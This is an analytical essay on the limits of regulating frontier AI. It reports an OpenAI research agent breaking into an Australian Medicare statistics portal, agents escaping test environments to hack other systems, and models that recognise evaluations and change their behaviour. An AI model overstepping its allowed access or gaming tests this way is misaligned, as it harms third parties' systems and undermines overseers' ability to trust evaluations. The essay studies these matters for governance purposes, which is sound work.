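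Amodei partly concedes the point, since the second step of the plan needs government support where the law restricts coordination between companies. Slowing the technology therefore depends on legislatures, even though their slowness is what made the idea attractive. But their task would be more manageable than keeping up with every model. Once a law required developers to prove their safeguards were adequate before each further step in capability, a late decision would hold back the developer, just as a late FDA decision holds back a drug company.

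## Gaps in what regulators can reach and understand

A regulator that decides in time can still fail if it has no authority over the actor responsible, or if its staff cannot tell what a system is doing. Authority usually stops at a border, and within that border it is limited by category, so a product safety agency deals with products and a prosecutor with crimes. Frontier AI does not fit neatly within either limit. A company can train a model in one country and sell it in dozens of others, and the model can cause harm abroad before the company has sold it to anyone.

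### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Mitchell's *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and file names.

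OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company told Australia 29 days after that, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, by emailing an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. Agency staff found the message the next afternoon during a routine check of the inbox and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

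Services Australia learned of the intrusion only because OpenAI, the company responsible for it, sent an email. The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and for the first 83 OpenAI had told no one outside the company. The nine-day delay that followed was embarrassing, but handling the email faster would have changed little.

Nobody in Australia then had much power to act. Services Australia could repair its own server but had no authority over OpenAI, and there was no AI regulator. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure. It adds that the incident may have affected three other government systems.

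The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) mentioned a possible law enforcement response, and several Australian AI experts wanted a prosecution. In November a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. He did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

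The law's intent requirement was probably a bigger obstacle than distance. Australia's Criminal Code covers hacking from abroad when the results occur in Australia, but its offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires someone who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff had asked for research on spending, and a court cannot convict the agent because it is not a person. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

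### Can the law catch up with an agent?

The legal theorist Scott Veitch thinks this kind of gap will widen until law can no longer constrain AI at all. In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), he borrows the term "a-legality" for conduct that courts cannot classify as either legal or illegal. A court can ask whether a company acted lawfully when it copied books from the internet to train a model. But Veitch argues that this question no longer makes sense when the trained model makes decisions that nobody programmed, because no legal person made them and software does not respond to punishment.

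That conclusion is too strong, because Parliament can close a gap of this kind with an ordinary statute. A dog has no legal personality either, and courts have made owners pay for dog bites for centuries. The review that Albanese commissioned after the breach made 18 recommendations, one of which suggests an offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit this offence if it developed a model that caused harm and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. A prosecutor would not have to show what the agent intended, or that anyone at the company wanted the break-in.

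Veitch describes a harder case, in which AI agents run on blockchains (shared ledgers that no single party controls) and hold their own money. If nobody operates such an agent, there may be nobody to charge. Where a known company runs the system, though, the missing category is a problem with how the law is drafted.

*Governing Hyperobjects*, an essay in the Network Law Review, attributes the problem to the nature of AI rather than the law's categories. It compares AI to global warming, which is spread over so much space and time that no regulator ever sees all of it, and concludes that regulators cannot control AI from outside. It proposes rules built into software instead, such as contracts that execute themselves. But the essay concedes that any particular AI system is easy to isolate and regulate as an ordinary object. Regulating particular systems covers most of what regulators want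 to do. The Medicare breach, for example, involved a particular operator and server on a particular date. Rules in software are also a weak defence against an agent that got in by making the server carry out its instructions without an account or password.

Australia plans a dedicated AI safety regulator in response to the June incident, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). It would impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents rapidly. None of this is law yet, and the government intends to legislate in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations would have officials consider reporting rules, but don't create a duty or set a start date. PM&C's *Rapid Review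 into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the full review by the prime minister's department, calls the breach an early real-world example of the governance challenges of advanced AI.

The penalties should reach a foreign company that earns money in Australia, but they would do little against one that doesn't. A reporting duty still relies on the company to notice the incident and report it.

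### The European inquiries and the research exemption

The European Union has already solved part of this problem. The AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so the European Commission's new powers extend to American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell in Europe, and both have disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had reportedly asked the two companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

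The Commission may find that the law it enforces does not cover the conduct. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped.

The same article says that the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent inside someone else's server has clearly left the laboratory. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system complies with the rules. A company can argue that it wasn't running such a trial and that the agent got out by accident. On that reading, the Act covers a planned field test but not an unplanned break-in, which is odd for a safety law.

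The Commission has a better argument if an escaped agent ran on a model that the company had already released, or on a close variant of one. Providers of the most capable models on the market must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against cyber threats and report serious incidents. OpenAI reported its summer incidents to the EU's AI Office, which weakens any claim that the Act doesn't cover them, although a careful company might report incidents without accepting that it had to. Timing could also help the companies, because the known OpenAI incidents began in May and the Commission could not enforce these rules before August.

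Legislators chose this exemption and can change it. It suits a university group whose experiments affect nobody outside the building. A narrower exemption could exclude the largest developers whenever their agents can reach the open internet. The EU amended other parts of the Act in about seven months, so governments could probably close this gap if they wanted to.

### Rost on governors and governed

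Even with wider authority, regulators would still oversee systems they do not understand. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the Medicare breach, although it had every log. The volume of logs was enough to explain that delay, since any engineer could have recognised the break-in once they saw it. Tony Rost argues that a deeper difficulty lies ahead.

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost argues that theories of good government assume a "rough parity of cognitive architecture" between those who govern and those who are governed. This premise went unstated because it had always held. John Rawls required that citizens be able to follow the reasons for the laws that bind them. Philip Pettit defined freedom as not being subject to anyone's uncontrolled power to interfere in one's life, even if the person holding that power is benevolent. This freedom requires people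 who can recognise and contest arbitrary treatment. Neither requirement can be met if one side cannot follow the other's thinking.

Rost checks the premise against an extreme case, in which a superintelligent AI holds limited constitutional authority over people, for example to verify that states comply with a treaty. He assumes the AI is at least trying to do its job. His test uses six dimensions, each of which is a necessary condition.

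| Dimension | What it asks | What Rost thinks a remedy would take |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people follow the reasons for decisions that bind them? | New political theory |
| Accountability | Must the authority explain itself, and can someone penalise it? | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Technical progress, though this is contested |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does to them? | New political theory |
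| Subsidiarity | Does it handle only what lower levels of government cannot? | Better institutional design |
| Resilience | Does the wider system survive if it fails? | Better institutional design |

Subsidiarity and resilience are difficult but familiar problems. Independent courts could police the limits of the AI's mandate, and several AIs could check one another so that no single failure brings down the whole system. Rost sees no comparable solution for legitimacy or non-domination. A diligent citizen can work through a judge's 200-page opinion, but publishing an AI's full reasoning does not help if its advantage comes from reasoning that no human mind can perform.

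He also expects safeguards that now fail separately to start failing together. Today, a central bank may explain its decisions badly but still have to answer to legislators who can replace its leadership. Suppose three safeguards each miss one serious abuse in five. If they fail independently, all three miss the same abuse only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If they all fail whenever the overseers cannot follow the AI's reasoning, and this happens in one case in five, all three miss it 20% of the time.

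One objection is that Rost's choice of tests guarantees the result. He takes them from democratic theory, which values reasons that people can understand, and applies them to something he has defined as beyond understanding. He answers that the same tests give varied results for existing institutions, with central banks doing well on accountability and secret sentencing software doing badly on legitimacy. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superintelligence could have passed them. Rost more or less accepts this and treats the failure as a discovery about the theories.

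A better objection is that people can often check an answer without following how someone found it. Proof-checking software can confirm a proof that no mathematician has read. Rost allows for this by suggesting that an AI might have authority only in areas where people can judge the outcome. The strength of the objection then depends largely on how many government decisions can be checked this way. A speed limit for AI research would be hard to check, because nobody can see what would have happened otherwise.

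### How existing arrangements score

Rost's companion paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, reverses the roles and assesses how well people govern AI now. It scores six arrangements on the same six dimensions and orders the arrangements by how far the AI's abilities approach or exceed those of its overseers. International inspection of nuclear material serves as a comparison outside that order.

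| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| FDA rules for AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| Europe's AI legislation | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
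| Nuclear inspection | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

The scores get worse towards the bottom, as the theory predicts. Excluding nuclear inspection, the arrangements have 3, 1, 3, 4 and 6 strained or failing marks, from top to bottom. But the arrangements at the bottom are also the youngest and have the weakest legal powers. Rost acknowledges that ordering the cases by institutional maturity would fit about as well, and that the pattern depends heavily on the voluntary commitments. One person assigned all 36 scores, and the AI Act was marked before the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

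Most of the low marks have little to do with how sophisticated the AI systems are. The British institute fails on corrigibility because no statute lets it demand access to a model or block a release, and a parliament could change that however capable the models are. Courts cannot inspect the sentencing software because its maker claims it is a trade secret, but it is a simple statistical tool that predicts reoffending barely better than untrained volunteers. The FDA does best, even though the devices it regulates are more sophisticated, because it has recall powers and long experience. One of its better ideas is to let a manufacturer state in advance which changes it may make to a device, so that only other changes need a new review.

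Rost's more lasting contribution is to distinguish obstacles to disclosure from conditions that make disclosure ineffective. A court order can overcome a trade secret, and more staff can reduce a backlog. But disclosure stops working when the system reacts to the inspection, as a model does when it recognises a test and changes its behaviour, or when the company being inspected also sets the test and interprets the result. A law can fix the second problem by bringing in outsiders, but not the first, because an outsider with full access may still see only the behaviour that the model produces for inspectors.

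### What an outside evaluator could establish

In October 2026, the evaluation group METR showed how much an outsider can determine about an AI developer's safety claims. Anthropic had published a report concluding that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's *Review of the ‘Misalignment in high-stakes settings’ section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined the argument for that conclusion, and METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right.

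METR weighed the reasons differently: it thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that a higher risk would have come to light. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

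Access mattered because someone with only the public report would have thought too well of the monitoring. METR's staff had no trouble following Anthropic's reasoning or disagreeing with it, as groups of human experts are still comparable in what they can understand. But METR could not establish whether the models had undetected aims. Its reassurance depends on the limits of particular models, so it will stop applying as models improve.

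### Overseeing experts without understanding them

People already depend on experts whose work they cannot assess. Few patients can judge a surgeon's technique, and few legislators could rebuild an economist's model. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that this dependence is rational, because experts work among peers who question and correct them. Alvin Goldman later suggested that an outsider choosing between experts might consider how well they answer rivals, what other experts think, how often they have been right and whether they have a conflict of interest.

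Rost replies that these criteria become unreliable when applied to frontier AI. A leading model has no settled community of peers whose disagreements outsiders could watch, and much of its track record comes from tests that it may have learned to recognise. This argument is persuasive about the models but less so about the companies that build them, because rivals, academics and groups such as METR can question the people who work there.

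Rival models might eventually provide the independent scrutiny that regulators lack. A regulator could use one company's model to look for flaws in the work of another's. This works best if the models make different mistakes. If their makers use similar data and training methods, the models may agree for the same bad reason, and a regulator that cannot judge the answer directly will struggle to tell whether their agreement is good evidence.

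An accountant auditing a company can ask its bank to confirm the balance, and the company cannot change the answer by behaving well during the audit. An evaluator of AI needs similar evidence that the model does not control, such as network records and logs of what its agents did in ordinary use. Those records led OpenAI to the Medicare breach. The developer holds them, so the quality of an audit depends on how much access a contract or law gives the evaluator.

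Liability requires the least understanding from the overseer. A court can make a company pay when its agent breaks into a portal, without knowing why the agent did it, and the prospect of paying gives the company, which knows most about the agent, a reason to prevent the next break-in. In the Medicare case, however, Albanese called the direct effects minor, so damages would have been small and deterred little. Australia also could not have sued over an intrusion it did not know about. Liability works much better alongside a duty to disclose, with a penalty for silence that does not depend on the size of the harm.

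### Rules that work with unequal information

Mechanism design is a branch of economic theory that looks for rules under which a better-informed party does what the rule-maker wants out of self-interest. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) apply it to a regulator that cannot look inside a model and sees only a limited sample of its results. They ask when the regulator can keep every rule-breaking provider out of the market without driving away any that comply.

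One proposed method has providers make a kind of bet on their own models. A provider pays a fee to enter, and the income its licence permits depends on how its model performs in testing. Suppose the fee is 15 and a provider that passes may earn up to 250. If a model that breaks the rule passes by luck no more than 6% of the time, its provider can expect to earn at most 0.06 × 250 = 15, which only covers the fee. A provider whose model complies and passes half the time can expect 125. Providers know which kind of model they have, so one whose model breaks the rule gains nothing by applying, and the regulator doesn't need to see the model's weights.

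Singh and colleagues tried this with two systems that identify birds in photographs. In the training pictures, 95% of waterbirds appeared against water, so a system could score well by looking at the background. The system that relied on this shortcut never earned back its fee of 15. The other, whose training had discouraged the shortcut, reached the cap of 250, largely by correctly classifying difficult pictures, such as waterbirds on land.

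They also prove that a rule can work this way only if the set of results that break it is closed and convex. Convexity means that if two models each break the rule, any random mixture of the two must break it too.

Many sensible rules fail this condition. A law might require accuracy above 70% for both men and women. One model scores 90% for men and 60% for women, and another scores 60% for men and 90% for women, so both break the law. A provider that sends each query to one of them at random scores 75% for both groups and passes, without having improved either model. The regulator cannot just reject that result, because an honest provider whose single model scores 75% for both groups would look the same from outside.

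The regulator could instead require the average of the two scores to exceed 80%. Both models average 75%, so any mixture of them does too, and mixing no longer gets the provider past the rule. But the new rule admits a model that scores 100% for men and 62% for women, and it excludes the honest provider at 75%. Checklists of several requirements, which regulators tend to like, are especially prone to this problem because a provider can combine models that each fail a different item. Whether the mixture evades the law depends on the law's purpose. If the law aims at equal average treatment, the provider has arguably complied.

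The result shows that unequal information alone does not make regulation fail if the regulator controls entry to the market and places the burden of proof on providers. This is encouraging for harms that a regulator can define and measure, such as unequal error rates, but less helpful for rare disasters. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, an evaluator needs about three million trials without a failure, and OpenAI found its Medicare breach among billions of runs.

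The proof also assumes that test results reflect the behaviour the rule governs. This assumption fails if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Singh and colleagues partly address this with a version in which the regulator keeps sampling a service after release and adjusts the licence as evidence accumulates, so that good behaviour in a single test counts for less. That version would suit a chatbot that millions of people use. It would have missed the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, because OpenAI was not offering that agent to anyone and a regulator would have had no service to sample.

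## Companies that can resist or shape their own oversight

Companies influence the rules that govern them, but the licensing scheme that Singh and colleagues propose assumes that a regulator writes the rules and companies respond to them. Companies lobby legislators and have information that regulators need. Governments also want their investment and products, so a company can influence policy by hinting that it might go elsewhere.

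### Concentrated gains and spread-out costs

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Economists now call this regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article.

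Stigler argued that a small group of producers will organise more easily than a mass of consumers, an idea he took from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021). Suppose that a weak safety rule saves five AI companies $200 million each, or $1 billion in total, and costs 300 million people an average of $10 each, or $3 billion. The country has a net loss of $2 billion. But each company has reason to spend millions to keep the rule weak, while hardly anyone would spend an evening reading a draft law to save $10.

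Stigler thought that industries would usually rather be protected from competitors than receive cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it. American oil refiners obtained import quotas that cost consumers $5 billion a year, though $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. In the early 1930s, railways used state weight limits against the new trucking business. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

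An AI company might gain from strict rules or from having none. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) notes that large drug companies can afford to prove a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. A demanding licence for AI models could similarly protect OpenAI and Google from newcomers, while having no licence would spare every developer the expense. A company's support for a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule would constrain it.

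Stigler's evidence only partly supported his thesis. The truck limits fitted the theory well, but when he tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained protective licences earlier, over half of the results were not statistically significant. Another essay in ProMarket describes Stigler's words "as a rule" as an overclaim.

Organised opponents can also win concessions from an industry. Data centres place concentrated burdens on the people who live near them, and residents have fought proposed projects across the United States. According to President Trump, AI executives agreed to give more money to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The future victims of an AI accident are much harder to organise because nobody knows who they will be.

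### Governments that need the investment

*Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) summarises a 1982 article in which the political scientist Charles Lindblom described a form of business power that does not require lobbying. A democratic government can forbid a company to do something, but it cannot order the company to invest or hire, so it has to make investment attractive. If a reform makes investment less attractive, companies cut back and unemployment rises. Politicians can foresee this and avoid the reform without anyone threatening them.

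Lindblom called this the "privileged position of business". Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, sees it in the dealings between Elon Musk and the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a factory.

American politicians have similar reasons to please AI companies. Rugaber and colleagues explain that spending on data centres has sped up the economy and lifted the stock market, and that higher share prices have encouraged wealthier Americans to spend more. On 29 September 2026 Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. He also warned that data centres would have to go overseas if local opposition continued.

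This power is stronger against some rules than others. Farrelly describes the market as repressing change without completely stopping it, and governments do raise minimum wages and tighten pollution limits. Testing a model and reporting accidents cost little compared with building a data centre, so a law requiring them is unlikely to drive much investment away. A limit on how fast AI may improve could drive away more, since investors are paying for the data centres because they expect much better models. Lindblom's argument therefore implies that governments will be most reluctant to adopt this kind of limit.

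### What regulators can afford to know

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) note in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that capture often works through gaps in expertise, "revolving doors" between government and industry jobs, and the power to set the agenda. It does not require corruption. An honest official who has to ask a developer how its model works will probably also learn to see the problem as the developer does.

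Trump used the gap in expertise to argue for leaving companies to police themselves. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he told reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because of their complexity. Regulators also need access to companies' internal correspondence, which contains much of what they need to know. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI disregarded staff concerns about the security of its models months before the breach at Hugging Face. An outside expert could easily have understood those concerns, but would have needed to be told about them.

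Governments can buy more expertise, but the United States has bought little. Official figures broadly support Kornbluh's comparison of the American AI testing centre with the FDA. Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the centre's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute. The FDA spends about a third of its roughly $7 billion budget on human drugs, which is slightly more than Kornbluh's figure of $2.1 billion and more than 200 times the institute's funding. The FDA's drug programme also does much more work, since it rules on thousands of applications and the testing centre does not approve anything.

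The American testing centre's small budget is a political choice, and Britain gives its AI Security Institute several times as much. The competition for staff is harder to fix. Kornbluh reports that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which left hundreds of its employees with more than $100 million each, enough for any one of them to fund the American centre for ten years.

Regulated companies can also pay for their regulator. Drug companies cover about two thirds of the cost of the FDA's drug programme through fees that Congress first imposed in 1992, and AI developers could easily afford a similar fee. The FDA's arrangement risks capture, especially since the agency negotiates its performance targets with the industry every five years. But the law sets the fees, so a company cannot withhold payment because it dislikes a decision.

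### Fines and the threat to leave

Even a well-staffed regulator needs penalties that matter to a very rich company. The AI Act caps the European Commission's fines on large developers at 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. If the company has a 25% chance of being caught and fined that amount, the expected fine is €150 million. A company that cared only about its expected profit would break the rule whenever it stood to gain more than this.

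This company takes in €150 million in less than three days. Not all of that is profit, but reaching the market a month before a rival could well be worth more than €150 million. To deter a gain of €300 million, the Commission would have to raise the chance of punishment to 50%. No fine within the limit could deter a gain above €600 million, even if punishment were certain. The limit also favours fast-growing companies because it is based on the previous year's turnover. If turnover has tripled since then, 3% of the old figure is only 1% of the new one.

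A fine is rarely the only cost of breaking the law. Customers may leave, injured parties may sue, and the Commission can restrict market access. Suppose the same company earns a fifth of its turnover, €4 billion a year, in the EU. A 5% chance of losing that market for a year would reduce its expected revenue by €200 million, more than the expected fine in the example.

AI companies can also put pressure on European regulators by threatening to withhold their products. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. Meta went further in July 2024, saying it would keep its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. A market of 450 million people can usually do without one product, particularly when rivals are keen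 to replace it, but a small country has less bargaining power.

### How an unused model can change the rules

A new AI model can lead a regulator to change its rules even if nobody adopts the model. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) shows this with a bargaining game. Two players each choose an AI model to bargain for them, and a regulator chooses the rules, such as what each side knows and how many rounds they have. The regulator wants the fairest result and can predict which models the players will choose under any set of rules.

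At first there are four models, and the best available rules give a fairness score of 1.00. Alice earns 0.49 and Bob 0.50. Then Alice releases a fifth model. Under the old rules she would use it, and fairness would fall to 0.976, so the regulator switches to rules under which neither side wants the new model and fairness is 0.990. Alice now earns 0.52 and Bob 0.46. Alice gains and Bob loses even though nobody uses the fifth model, because the possibility that she would use it led the regulator to change the rules.

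Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect. To see how common it might be, they used a benchmark's records of about 80,000 games between 13 language models to calculate the effects of more than 50,000 hypothetical model releases. Many releases helped one side and hurt the other. In up to about 30% of those cases, the regulator had changed the rules because of a model that neither side ended up using.

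Giving the regulator the power to ban one model made the effect more common. In bargaining games with a regulator that aimed for fairness, the effect's share rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. The regulator then chooses rules and a ban together, and a new release can change which combination is best. Sometimes the best response is to ban a different model and leave the new one available. The effect becomes rarer once the regulator can ban enough models to remove most of the threats.

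The regulator in these games is far better informed and quicker than any real one, because it knows how every model will perform and can rewrite the rules after each release. A parliament that takes years to amend a law is harder to steer in this way, but it will often be left with the wrong rules. In the games, the old rules were no longer the best after 43% to 53% of the releases. The study also does not model a company's decision to release something, so it identifies an opportunity for manipulation without showing that any company has used it.

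### The OpenAI board in November 2023

Some AI companies have tried to build a constraint into their own structure. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and when it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, the non-profit's board kept legal control. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Microsoft committed about $13 billion to the company but had no vote on the board.

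On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to join him, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the directors resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

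The board's legal authority was never in serious doubt, but the directors could not sustain their decision. If the staff had left, the directors would have controlled a company with almost no employees, while the people who left continued their work at Microsoft. Lindblom's argument about governments also applies to this board. The directors could dismiss an executive, but they could not compel employees to stay or investors to keep funding the company.

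The episode was a poor test of whether a board can stop a dangerous project, though. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety. The directors also gave their staff very little explanation. With clear evidence of danger and a successor whom employees respected, the directors might have kept enough staff to prevail.

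The board also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. If so, it found out too late to restrain the launch.

### Promises that companies can rewrite

Most companies have relied on published promises. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that seven leading companies made voluntary commitments in July 2023 and eight more followed in September. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also wrote detailed frameworks that named dangerous capabilities and said what the company would do if a model acquired them. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) describes the promise to stop at a threshold as new, but points out that each company sets its own thresholds, judges its own compliance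 and can revise the framework at will.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a third version, which dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe it as the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member defended the new flexibility as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

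A company that writes its own policy can always change it. This creates a commitment problem, because a promise is hard to believe when whoever makes it will later be free to break it. Odysseus avoided this problem by having his crew tie him to the mast with ropes he could not untie, so that he could not steer towards the Sirens when he heard them sing. A promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, which is also when a company has the most reason to change the policy.

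Other developers have kept similar flexibility. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that an outside review in July 2026 found leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. By that month, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, which provides for external review of the company's risk reports and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

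Voluntary policies still affect what companies do. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run in August 2026, after researchers rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under OpenAI's framework. In late September the company halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. These pauses cost real money, so the policies are more than publicity. But OpenAI controlled the timing of both the pauses and any restart.

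### The "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after that rollout stopped, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Each company promised to adopt "robust internal controls", work with an independent external auditor, and set up a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

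According to Rugaber and colleagues, some signatories were already doing parts of what the accord calls for, or had promised to. Those parts do not constrain them. The accord could still matter as a first draft of a law, since the text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, but Trump opposes federal legislation.

The accord relies heavily on board committees. OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that such a committee could identify a danger and still be unable to stop work that employees and investors want to continue.

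The auditors may also not be fully independent. METR's review of Anthropic shows that outsiders with access can find weaknesses that the public cannot see. But an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, in their 2013 study *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors falsely reported compliance far less often, and the plants cut their pollution.

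A bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would apply part of this remedy to AI by having the government assign the testers, as Kornbluh describes. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the largest developers, instead plan to launch their own standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They probably know better than anyone what a good standard would contain, but their smaller competitors might have to meet the standard they write, which is the kind of arrangement Stigler warned about.

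### When the public pays attention

Business power depends a good deal on whether voters are paying attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulated hostile takeovers. Few voters cared about the subject, and politicians largely deferred to the managers of large companies, who cared intensely and knew the details. Managers found it harder to get their way on executive pay, which angered the public. When an issue is prominent, politicians can lose votes by siding with business, and managers' expertise and private access count for less.

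Trump left the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, off the list of agencies he said would deal with the misuse of AI. A day later Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that the FTC was already investigating the two companies, both of which had signed his accord. In mid-October Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the FTC had sent subpoenas to both. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* placed the subpoenas in the context of growing public concern about the risks of frontier models.

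The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. That power could give voluntary promises some legal force, because a company that doesn't test its models the way it says it does may have deceived its customers. This legal risk also gives company lawyers a reason to make future promises vaguer.

Private plaintiffs can sue AI companies without waiting for an agency to act. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, brought under a California computer-crime law. Anthropic warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share offering. The warning shows that companies take the possibility of large damages seriously, but it does not prove that they have changed their behaviour, because they have to disclose such risks.

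The November 2026 midterm elections tested the power of the AI industry's money. Leading the Future, a campaign group, had launched in 2025 to oppose strict regulation, with more than $100 million, much of it from AI investors and executives. In its post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer judged that the industry's groups did poorly, that groups favouring AI safety did well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The pro-safety side also had industry money, including $20 million that Anthropic gave to one group. AI seemed to decide few races outside some local contests and ballot measures. But the election showed that a large campaign fund cannot reliably buy the outcome when companies disagree and voters are paying attention.

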